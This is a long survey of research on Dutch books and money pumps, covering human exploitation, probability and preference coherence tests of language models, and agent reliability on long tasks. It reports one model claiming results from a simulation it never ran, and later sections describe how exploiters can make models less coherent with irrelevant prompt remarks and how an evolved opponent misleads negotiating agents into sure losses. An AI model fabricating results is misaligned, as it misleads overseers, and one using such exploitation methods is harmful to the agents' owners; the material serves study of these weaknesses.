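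The losses ended when members cancelled, but on average more than two months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that people are too optimistic about their future self-control or efficiency. Members expect to go more often than they do, and expect to cancel promptly if they don't. These members were miscalibrated more than incoherent, and their loss grew roughly in proportion to the number of months.

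Gym members could see this loss by counting their visits and reading their bills, whereas luck can hide the losses of a forecaster who buys slightly overpriced tickets. The important difference from a money pump is that the loss continues if the victim does nothing. An academic can keep the money by ignoring the dean, but a gym contract renews automatically, so a member who ignores it goes on paying. Refusing offers is a good defence only when people have to act to lose money.

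Shoppers can also waste money when no one exploits them. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) describe a consumer who buys, say, one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and two apples and one pear when the prices are reversed. Each basket costs $5, but swapping them would have cost $4 each time for the same food overall, so the consumer wastes $2, which an arbitrageur could take. Lanier and colleagues prove that if prices and purchases keep following the same random pattern, the waste per period settles at a constant, so the total grows in proportion to the number of periods. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011) estimate from American households' food purchase records that the typical money-pump cost is about 6% of spending. Some of that may reflect changing tastes rather than mistakes, as when a family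 buys more ice cream in summer even though it costs more.

### Limits observed and limits assumed

Learning is the best documented limit on losses, but only for people who lost money, or heard how they could lose it, in an obvious way. The experiments don't show that people learn as fast when a loss is a few cents and its cause is unclear. The gym members took months to act even though their loss was clear and repeated.

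Competition limits exploiters' profits more than victims' losses. When twenty firms race to trade on a bank's mispriced currency quote, the bank loses the same amount whichever firm wins. Victims gain only if the race makes prices more consistent, as it seems to have done in the currency market. The theory of repeated money pumps also predicts that competing exploiters will offer their victims better terms. The fall in profits on Polymarket fits this prediction, but profits would also fall if traders spent more time chasing opportunities that had already gone.

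On Polymarket, price gaps persist when exploiting them ties up money. Trading costs discourage people from correcting these prices, so the inconsistency lasts longer but fewer people profit from it. The automated bookmakers described earlier, whose prices move with each trade, would lose only a fixed amount to traders who exploit such gaps. On Polymarket, people set their own prices and can keep posting bad ones.

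The idea that people leave after losing money is mostly an assumption. The laboratory subjects had to trade, so they could not leave. The market studies add up the gains of winning accounts but don't follow the losing ones, so they can't show whether the same few people kept losing or many people each lost a little once. The gym records do follow individuals, but for at most 36 monthly payments over three years. A small loss that grows in proportion to T would take thousands of decisions to become large.

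## Tests of coherence in language models

A language model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, and it treats each one as if it were the first unless its operator supplies a record of earlier conversations. In laboratory experiments, people were protected from further losses because they could learn to recognize a repeated series of trades and could leave with their remaining money. A model lacks these protections unless someone builds them in. The size of the inconsistency in a single set of answers therefore matters more for a model than for a person.

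### Fourteen prices for one trading day

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models to estimate probabilities for share returns. Each model saw a company's last 60 daily returns, usually without the company's name. Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges: a large fall (more than one standard deviation), a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "a small fall or a small rise". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation. Andrews and Sarkar repeated this for 100 stock-days (pairs of a company and a date) from late 2025.

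They then treated the 14 probabilities as prices of $1 tickets and searched for the best Dutch book. Each ticket could be bought or sold in any amount, up to a gross stake of $1 across all the bets. The guaranteed profit from a set of bets was its lowest profit across the four ranges. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value of a sum under fixed limits, found the bets with the highest guaranteed profit. That profit is zero only if the 14 prices are coherent, and otherwise equals their distance from the nearest coherent prices.

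In one example, a model gave a 40% probability to a small fall in a share price, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. At those probabilities, a ticket paying $1 on the fall and another on the rise cost 78.33 cents together, while a ticket paying $1 on either happening costs 81.67 cents. An exploiter buys a third of each of the first two tickets from the model and sells it a third of the last, for a gross stake of $1. The profit is a third of 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents, whatever the share price does.

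GPT-OSS-120B, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 that anyone can download, had the lowest average, 0.0021 per dollar of gross stake. Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral AI, had the highest, 0.199. A model would score 0.0021 if it gave 50.2% to both an event and its complement, and 0.199 if it gave about 70% to both. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

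GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average guaranteed loss, but its loss varied widely across the 100 stock-days. It was under a tenth of a cent on 52 of them, at least half a cent on 15, and at least 1 cent on 6.

The models varied much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because nobody can forecast a share's next move much better than by using its past frequencies. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but Andrews and Sarkar point out that a coherent forecaster can still be wrong, since one who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

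### The same error or a new one each time

Suppose a model should give 50% to an event and 50% to its complement, but each answer is off by a random amount, typically 1 percentage point. If the model trades at these odds on tickets that pay $1, a trader who can act on both answers at once can sell it both tickets when their prices total more than $1 and buy both when they total less. The profit averages about 1.1 cents a pair. But if the model gives new prices when the order arrives, the new errors are equally likely to help or hurt the trader, who gains nothing on average. The model's owner can also ask each question 25 times and use the average answer, which cuts the exploitable gap to about 0.2 cents.

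If a model always assigns 51% to both an event and its complement, its error can be the same size as that of a model whose answers vary randomly, but asking again doesn't reduce it. A trader who has found the error once can use it again the next day.

GPT-OSS-120B mostly repeats the same errors. Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, and 95% of its answers were identical every time, so averaging them reduced the guaranteed profit only modestly. But they worked out a new set of bets for each stock-day, so the experiment does not show that one set would keep working from day to day. An exploiter might have to collect 14 new prices and run the program each time, which would take very little computing.

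### What else is in the question

GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in one question. The remaining inconsistency was about as large as rounding would produce. Asking for the probabilities of an event and its complement together also helped. These methods are useful to an owner who controls how people query the model, but an exploiter would ask one question at a time.

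More information often made the answers worse. Listing how often past returns landed in each range improved coherence, but telling the model to count those returns itself and start from the proportions made it much less coherent, and so did adding a news headline about the company.

Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person asking, such as that they had had coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes increased incoherence, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. The most damaging were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the person's gut feeling was around 70%. Even if an investor's optimism were informative, it would justify moving all 14 prices together, not making them contradict one another. A simple pull towards the number mentioned would explain the result, because drawing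 every answer towards 70% raises the price of an event and of its complement at once.

Sets of questions with more logical connections also produced larger Dutch books. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two companies on the same day, adding questions about joint events, such as both shares falling slightly, raised the guaranteed profit by an average of 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's score in the basic test. Extra questions can never lower the best available profit, so they also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. The profit was higher when the joint events exactly made up one of the single events, by 0.001 for two companies and 0.002 for two days. If a model priced thousands of related things, there would be many such connections among them.

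### A bookmaker whose prices move

An exploiter earns much less if prices react to trading. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency as the guaranteed profit from trading with a bookmaker who starts with the model's probabilities and adjusts them by Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, with the liquidity parameter b set at $1. If the model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its complement, the profit is about 1 cent. With 50% and 51%, it is only about a hundredth of a cent. A thousand such pairs with both prices at 50.2% would yield less than 2 cents in total.

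The profit under this rule depends on where the probabilities lie as well as on the size of the gap. The sum of 89% and 1% is also 10 points away from 100%, but these probabilities give a profit of nearly 6 cents, since the rule gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues wanted this, because a shift from 1% to 11% is a larger change of opinion than one from 50% to 60%.

One study tested ten logical rules on questions from forecasting websites and news articles. For example, one rule requires the probabilities of two events to add up to the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both do. A model failed a test if someone could make a guaranteed profit of at least 1 cent by betting against its probabilities. This threshold kept small variations between runs from counting as failures. The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5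 Sonnet, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The more durable finding is that models with fewer violations also forecast better. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities, while violations of other rules had almost no correlation with accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to repair the forecasts. Their program generated related questions, simulated trading between the model's answers, and reported the resulting prices as the new forecasts. These forecasts followed the consistency rules that the program used, but they were no more accurate and no more consistent with other rules. An agent repaired this way can still be exploited through other kinds of inconsistency.

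### Revising a probability on new evidence

A model that overreacts to evidence is open to a diachronic Dutch book, like the forecaster with the barometer. Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and a test identifies the right one 80% of the time. After the test, the model always gives 95% to the class indicated, when Bayes' rule gives 80%. Before the test, an exploiter pays the model 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the test is right. Afterwards, the exploiter sells the ticket back for 95 cents, for a sure profit of 15 cents. If the model always said 65% after the test, the exploiter could make the same profit by selling the ticket first and buying it back afterwards.

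*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026), a study from Oxford, measured how well language models update their probabilities on new evidence. One of its two tasks uses invented proteins in eight classes. The model receives a starting probability for each class and the chance of each experimental result for each class, then chooses up to six experiments. These figures determine the correct probabilities, so Filbry and colleagues could compare the model's answers with the exact ones at every step.

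Whether a model wrote out its reasoning before answering explained most of the difference in how closely it followed Bayes' rule. Five models that did not reason this way departed from the rule within a few experiments. By the end, the probability they gave to the right class was more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning turned on, the three models that offered it came very close to the exact answers, and one of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent over ten rounds of the guessing game Twenty Questions.

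A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that the problem needed a simulation but reported results from one it had never run. When it could execute code, it ran the simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

The same study repeated the comparison between separate and joint questions. It tested three rules: two descriptions of one event should get the same probability, an event should never be less likely than something that implies it, and the probabilities of a full list of alternatives should add up to 100%. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the cases allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. The samples are small, but the results agree with what Andrews and Sarkar found when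 they asked for all 14 prices at once. An exploiter who can open a new conversation for each question gets less coherent answers.

### Orderly preferences and favourite letters

Losses from inconsistent preferences are harder to measure in money, because a preference cycle shows that a money pump exists but not how much the model would pay for each step. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer immediately with one letter, A or B.

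The models consistently ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above one that was worse on both. If a model ranked X above Y and Y above Z, it nearly always ranked X above Z. Eleven models did so in at least 95% of testable cases, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, in 86%.

Option letters and positions also affected the choices. A consistent chooser who sees the same portfolio as both option A and option B should pick each half the time, but GPT-4o put more than 99% of its probability on one of them. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the first two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other, but it did for every model. Gemma 4's score on Buchanan and Foster's index corresponds to a 15-fold change in these odds, while the best score, from Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a change of about a sixth.

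Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in a preference for one letter between identical portfolios, since the result is the same either way. But the preference could cause losses if it extends to portfolios that are almost identical. A seller could offer the model a fund that matches its current one except for a fee 1 cent higher, and list the new fund under the favoured letter. Once the model accepts, the seller could offer another fund that is a cent worse. Like the self-torturer, the model accepts each step because the difference is too small to outweigh its preference, and after T trades it has lost T cents.

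The tests for cycles would not detect inconsistencies caused by position bias, because Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two scores before checking for cycles. Averaging is a sensible way to find out what a model prefers apart from that bias, but a seller who writes the menu chooses the order of the options, so the bias can still affect what the model picks.

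Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that averages can mislead. They asked five models, without reasoning, which of two moral violations was worse, using violations of seven principles such as fairness and loyalty. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles if it had to follow that ranking at least half the time on each pair, but this fell to 8 sets if it had to follow the ranking nine times in ten. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

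However, when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Averaging can produce a consistent ranking even when every set of choices is cyclic. Suppose that with one wording a model picks X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 60% and Z over X 60%, and that with another wording it picks X over Z 90% of the time, Z over Y 55% and Y over X 60%. Both sets of choices are cyclic, in opposite directions. On average, though, the model picks X over Y 65% of the time, Y over Z 52.5% and X over Z 65%, which ranks X first, Y second and Z third.

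Earlier tests, several of which Andrews (2026) summarises in *Revealed Rationality*, found fewer problems. Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend on two goods at varying prices, and on average, shrinking each budget by less than 0.3% would have been enough to make its choices consistent. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility. But Wen (2025) found that giving a model a role, such as "biotechnology expert", made its purchases substantially less consistent. Andrews also notes that two-good tests with few budgets leave little room for contradictions. Most of the evidence for consistency therefore comes from simple choices in a fixed setting.

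### Whether stronger models do better

Reasoning makes models' preferences more coherent, as it does their updating. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value. Prompting a model to feel an emotion, or altering its internal activity to induce one, lowered compliance modestly, with larger drops at higher strengths.

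Some anomalies remained when the models reasoned. Tak and colleagues report a reversed endowment effect. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and the reverse would mean paying more for an item than one would sell it for. If a model did this in real trades, a dealer could repeatedly sell it the same item and buy it back for less.

General ability predicts coherence less reliably than reasoning does. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than the other models they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both released in 2026 and are far more capable. They had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for detailed study because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent, so its lead isn't surprising, but it does show that newer models aren't necessarily more coherent. Reasoning can't do much about contradictions between separate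 conversations, because the model sees only one conversation at a time. Reasoning models' success on protein problems, where they have all the information they need, is therefore a poor guide to how consistently they price related things for different customers.

### Training against a bettor

If incoherence costs money, one could train a model by penalizing it for its losses. Dragonevskiy tried this in September 2026 on small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. This work needs more caution than the other studies here because it has one author and no outside review. He describes the experiments as pre-registered, but he kept the records himself instead of filing them with a registry. He does report the criteria his experiments failed, including one that should have ended the project by his own rule.

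He began by measuring how much a bettor could win from untrained models. When the questions all took the same form, typical losses were close to zero. When he asked the same thing as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, the average guaranteed profit per dollar of gross stake was 15 cents for the smallest model, 2 cents for one with 3 billion parameters and 6 cents for the largest. The largest model was consistent about capital cities but not about which of two mountains was higher.

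He argues that ordinary training causes this. Suppose half the texts come from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the first author writes 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly assigns the claim a probability of 60% when asked formally and 40% when asked informally. A bettor can buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data won't help, because the model already predicts correctly. During training, style is evidence of who wrote a text, but in use the person asking chooses the style, and that choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

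In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy rewarded the smallest model for correct answers and penalised it by the profit of the best possible bettor, who could bet on an event and its negation or on two forms of one question. Profit from negations fell from 24 cents to 0.3 cents per dollar of gross stake. But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent without being accurate, and its answers to questions that required chained reasoning were no better than chance. He found that a model could do this by giving 50% to everything or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

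The second way is dangerous for an agent that bets. A model that gives 99% to a claim and 1% to its negation can't lose to a Dutch book on that pair. But if the claims it gives 99% are true only 80% of the time, and it pays 99 cents for tickets that pay $1 when the claim is true, it loses an average of 19 cents per ticket. That is probably more than the sure loss that training removed. The model is now like the coherent but miscalibrated forecaster in the first section.

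Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on facts with known answers. Eight of ten runs remained stable. The profit available from differences between a model's answers to different forms of a question averaged 4 cents, compared with 12 cents for models trained on correct answers alone. Accuracy on new facts was slightly higher (85% against 83%). The accuracy penalty alone didn't reduce the profit in this way, so the betting penalty was responsible for the improvement. With the same settings, one of four runs on the largest model collapsed. No runs collapsed under two gentler settings, but he tried each only twice.

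He also found that the largest model was almost perfectly coherent before any training, but was also nearly certain about almost everything. This casts doubt on some good coherence scores elsewhere, so a test for Dutch books needs to be paired with a test of calibration.

### A thousand hypothetical books

As Andrews and Sarkar stress, nobody could trade at the prices in these tests, so any projection from those prices is hypothetical. Suppose that an exploiter could place 1,000 Dutch books, each on a new stock-day with a gross stake of $1, that the model's average incoherence never changed, and that trading cost 0.3% of the gross stake, or 0.3 cents a book. The third row below assumes a tenfold rise in incoherence, roughly the largest increase that an irrelevant remark caused.

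| Model and conditions | Profit per $1 of gross stake | 1,000 books, no costs | 1,000 books after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, all 14 events in one question | about 0.00005 | about $0.05 | −$2.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one event per question | 0.0021 | $2.07 | −$0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with a damaging remark | about 0.02 | about $21 | about $18 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, one event per question | 0.199 | $199.40 | $196.40 |

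Trading costs barely matter against the least coherent model, but they wipe out the whole profit against the most coherent one if the exploiter places every book. However, the exploiter knows each book's guaranteed profit before trading and can skip those that don't cover the cost. On the distribution that Andrews and Sarkar report, about 150 of the 1,000 books would be worth at least half a cent each. Trading only the profitable books would earn between $0.60 and $1.30 after costs. That is small, but it would grow in proportion to the number of stock-days, and books of $1,000 instead of $1 would bring in $600 to $1,300 if the model accepted them at the same prices.

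The exploiter may also write the question. By mentioning a phone battery in it, an exploiter trading with GPT-OSS-120B could move the model from the second row of the table to the third, turning the exploiter's loss of 93 cents into a profit of about $18. A trading cost that protects a model from passive exploiters may not protect it from one who can make it less coherent first.

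## AI agents in long runs

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or buying things, and shows it the result of each action before it chooses the next. A run can include hundreds of actions, and a company can start thousands of runs a day. A small defect can therefore do damage by spoiling the rest of a run, recurring in every run, or both.

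### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the resulting error into bias, the error of the average answer, and variance, the scatter of individual answers around it. A model that picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question every time has only bias. If its picks are scattered over several options, part of its error is variance. Error-incoherence is their term for the share of the error that comes from variance.

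Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in which automatic tests check an agent's repair. Suppose each test scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the agent passes one test with probability p. Its average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so the variance share, or error-incoherence, is p. An agent that fails the test in every run has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that fails it in one run out of ten has 90%, so a high value can occur with few failures.

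The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Besides working on software, they answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. When Hägele and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. This might be because harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. The longer half of the runs had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

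Making models larger didn't solve the problem. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and, less clearly, higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, then let each model continue from its own output. Bias fell faster than variance as the models got bigger, so the larger ones moved towards the right point on average but still strayed from it in individual runs.

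Error-incoherence differs from the incoherence that a bookmaker can exploit. A bookmaker profits most easily from a model that makes the same pricing error every time, and such a model has an error-incoherence of 0.

The total loss from errors over many decisions depends on whether the errors can cancel. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases and misjudges each price by $1. If it always overpays, it loses $10,000. If it overpays or underpays at random with equal probability, its net loss or gain is typically no more than about $100. Failed tasks don't cancel, because succeeding at one task doesn't make up for failing another. An agent with a 1% failure rate fails about 100 of 10,000 tasks, whether or not the failures are random.

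When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. An agent that has sent an e-mail or deleted a file can't average over other attempts, so they expect variance to accumulate along a run unless something corrects it. They conclude that advanced AI systems on hard tasks will fail more often through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. They also worry that bias would dominate if developers trained very capable models on a badly chosen objective.

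### Success rates on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how often agents succeed as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open models tried each task three times in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 runs in total. These are the success rates in the simpler set-up:

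| Time a person needs | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% | 53.5% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% | 12.1% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% | 12.1% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% | 8.1% |

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with task length than it would if each step carried the same independent risk. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps, it should complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it completed 22.2%. They attribute the gap to persistent errors, because an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to keep acting on it.

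The strongest models don't fit this account. The same calculation predicts 74.5% for DeepSeek V3, but it completed 84.8%. The factor of four also predicts a smaller drop than human task times would. A one-hour task takes a person at least 12 times as long as a five-minute one, so a constant risk per human minute would give DeepSeek V3 a success rate of 41% or less on one-hour tasks.

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. If each action carries a small risk, the damage should grow with the number of actions.

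Failures also cluster on particular tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test, τ-bench, in which GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and had a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 39% chance of failure on every attempt, that figure would have been 2%, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. An exploiter can look for a task on which the agent fails and return to it.

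Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by adding steps that an agent can't skip or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew, planning errors and forgotten instructions made up a larger share of the failures. They describe the decline in performance as small errors compounding from step to step, but independent errors don't explain one of their examples, in which an agent may move a single block reliably and fail completely when a task needs three moves in a row. If each move independently succeeded 95% of the time, three in a row would succeed 86% of the time, so the longer task must expose a weakness that single moves don't.

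An agent can also hold on to an early mistake. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models discover hidden rules by experiment, in runs that exceeded 400 actions in the heaviest version. Scores fell as the number of hidden rules increased, and people did better than the models. One of the two main causes of failure was that agents stuck to the first pattern they noticed. More steps didn't always help. In a puzzle about alien genetics, DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly better when it could stop at will, which it did after about 12 actions, than when the number of experiments was fixed and it took about 71.

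### Testing a constant failure rate

The simplest model of failure over a long task is that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute it works. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model to explain data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a person needs to do it, and an agent's 50% horizon as the length at which it succeeds half the time. In Ord's model, this horizon is a half-life, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many steps, and the agent must get all of them right.

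Under this model, the expected loss is larger for one long unchecked task than for several short ones with the same total hours. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours does work worth $100 an hour, and a failed task is worth nothing. The agent fails 4.2% of one-hour tasks, so the expected loss over ten of them is $42. It fails 35% of ten-hour tasks, so the expected loss on one of them is $352. The expected loss on a task at first grows roughly with the square of its length, because longer tasks are both more likely to fail and worth more. Once failure is almost certain, the expected loss is close to the full value of the task, which grows in proportion to its length.

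The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data.

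Later figures fit the 0.32 ratio less well. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, at 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, a ratio below 0.2. These estimates are uncertain because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. They also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. But noise alone should push some ratios above 0.32, and they have repeatedly been below it.

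One explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Gus Hamilton found this pattern by fitting a more flexible curve to the data, and Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

However, the ratio can be low even if the risk stays constant throughout each task. If half the tasks of every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 32 hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 42 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks of 3 hours 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The difficult tasks account for most failures on short work, and the easy ones keep the success rate up on long work. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

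Zhao (2026) shows more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that for the type of curve METR fits, any ratio below one quarter is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. If the figures for Claude Mythos Preview are accurate, they therefore rule out a single constant rate shared by all tasks, but not a rate that is constant within each task and varies between tasks.

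Repeated runs can help show whether risk stays constant, rises or falls during a task. If it stays constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. If it rises, the two-hour task is riskier, and if it falls, the two short runs are. Zhao made this comparison with METR's public records, which cover 170 tasks in an older set and 228 in a newer one. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

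Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. For the five most capable models in the older set, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. Nine of the ten most capable models in the newer set showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao excluded tasks whose length METR had estimated rather than measured by timing people.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. It assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones as short tasks. The rate could also rise because longer tasks are harder for AI from the first minute, relative to the time people need for them, even if failure doesn't become more likely towards the end. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right from METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths.

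The direction matters to anyone who has to decide how long to let an agent run. Suppose that all tasks of a given length are equally hard and that an agent completes 16-hour tasks half the time. Depending on how the failure rate changes during a task, the same agent would look like this:

| Failure rate during a task | 80% horizon | Success on one 1-hour task | Success on all of sixteen 1-hour tasks | Success on one 64-hour task |
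|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 3 h 10 min | 90.5% | 20% | 16% |
| Stays constant | 5 h 9 min | 95.8% | 50% | 6% |
| Rises | 7 h 31 min | 98.9% | 84% | 0.4% |

(The falling case uses a Weibull curve, a standard model of failure over time, with a shape parameter of 0.7. The rising case uses 1.5.)

If the risk of failure falls as a session goes on, splitting a 16-hour job into sixteen fresh sessions lowers the chance that everything goes right from 50% to 20%, because every session starts with the riskiest period. If the risk rises, splitting the job raises the chance to 84%. Whether the risk falls, rises or stays constant, a person who checks the work every hour and has the agent redo the failed pieces would prevent most of the loss.

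### Opponents that search for profit

In these tests, nobody was trying to make the agent fail. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) added an opponent that searches for profit, a language model that follows written instructions. A program writes variants of those instructions, plays each one against the target agent, keeps those that earn the most on average, and repeats. The search uses no information except the profits, and the target doesn't change while it runs.

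In their bargaining game, two players divide 100 units and each has a private cost of 30. A deal therefore creates a surplus of 40, and an even split gives each player 20. Either player can refuse, in which case both get nothing. Wang and colleagues played 20 games against each of six targets before and after the search. They then had each target model read its worst games and write a short list of rules for itself, and played the same opponent again. The table shows average profits per game:

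| Target | Opponent before the search | Opponent after the search | Target after the search | Target with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the opponent got about half the surplus from every target. Afterwards, all six targets lost money on average, although they could have got zero by refusing. When players make a deal, their profits add up to 40, but the averages for GPT-5.2's games add up to 26, which implies that GPT-5.2 made a deal in 13 of the 20 games and refused in the other 7. It lost about 20 units in each deal.

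GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest guaranteed loss in Andrews and Sarkar's tests of share forecasts, but it lost more than any other target here. The opponents won mostly by misleading the targets about their situation rather than by finding contradictions between their prices, so giving coherent answers to separate questions did little to protect the targets. The target still took a sure loss by its own figures, because it accepted less than its stated cost.

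Wang and colleagues compare profits before and after the search but don't report them by round. If GPT-OSS-120B kept playing the same way, it would lose 25,000 units over another 1,000 games. The search may have missed better strategies, so the measured losses are a lower limit on exploitability.

The added rules turned every average loss into a gain, but the gains were only 1.6 to 9.3 units, far less than an even split. These tests also used the same opponent that the rules came from. In preliminary tests against opponents that searched again for weaknesses, most of the repaired targets held up.

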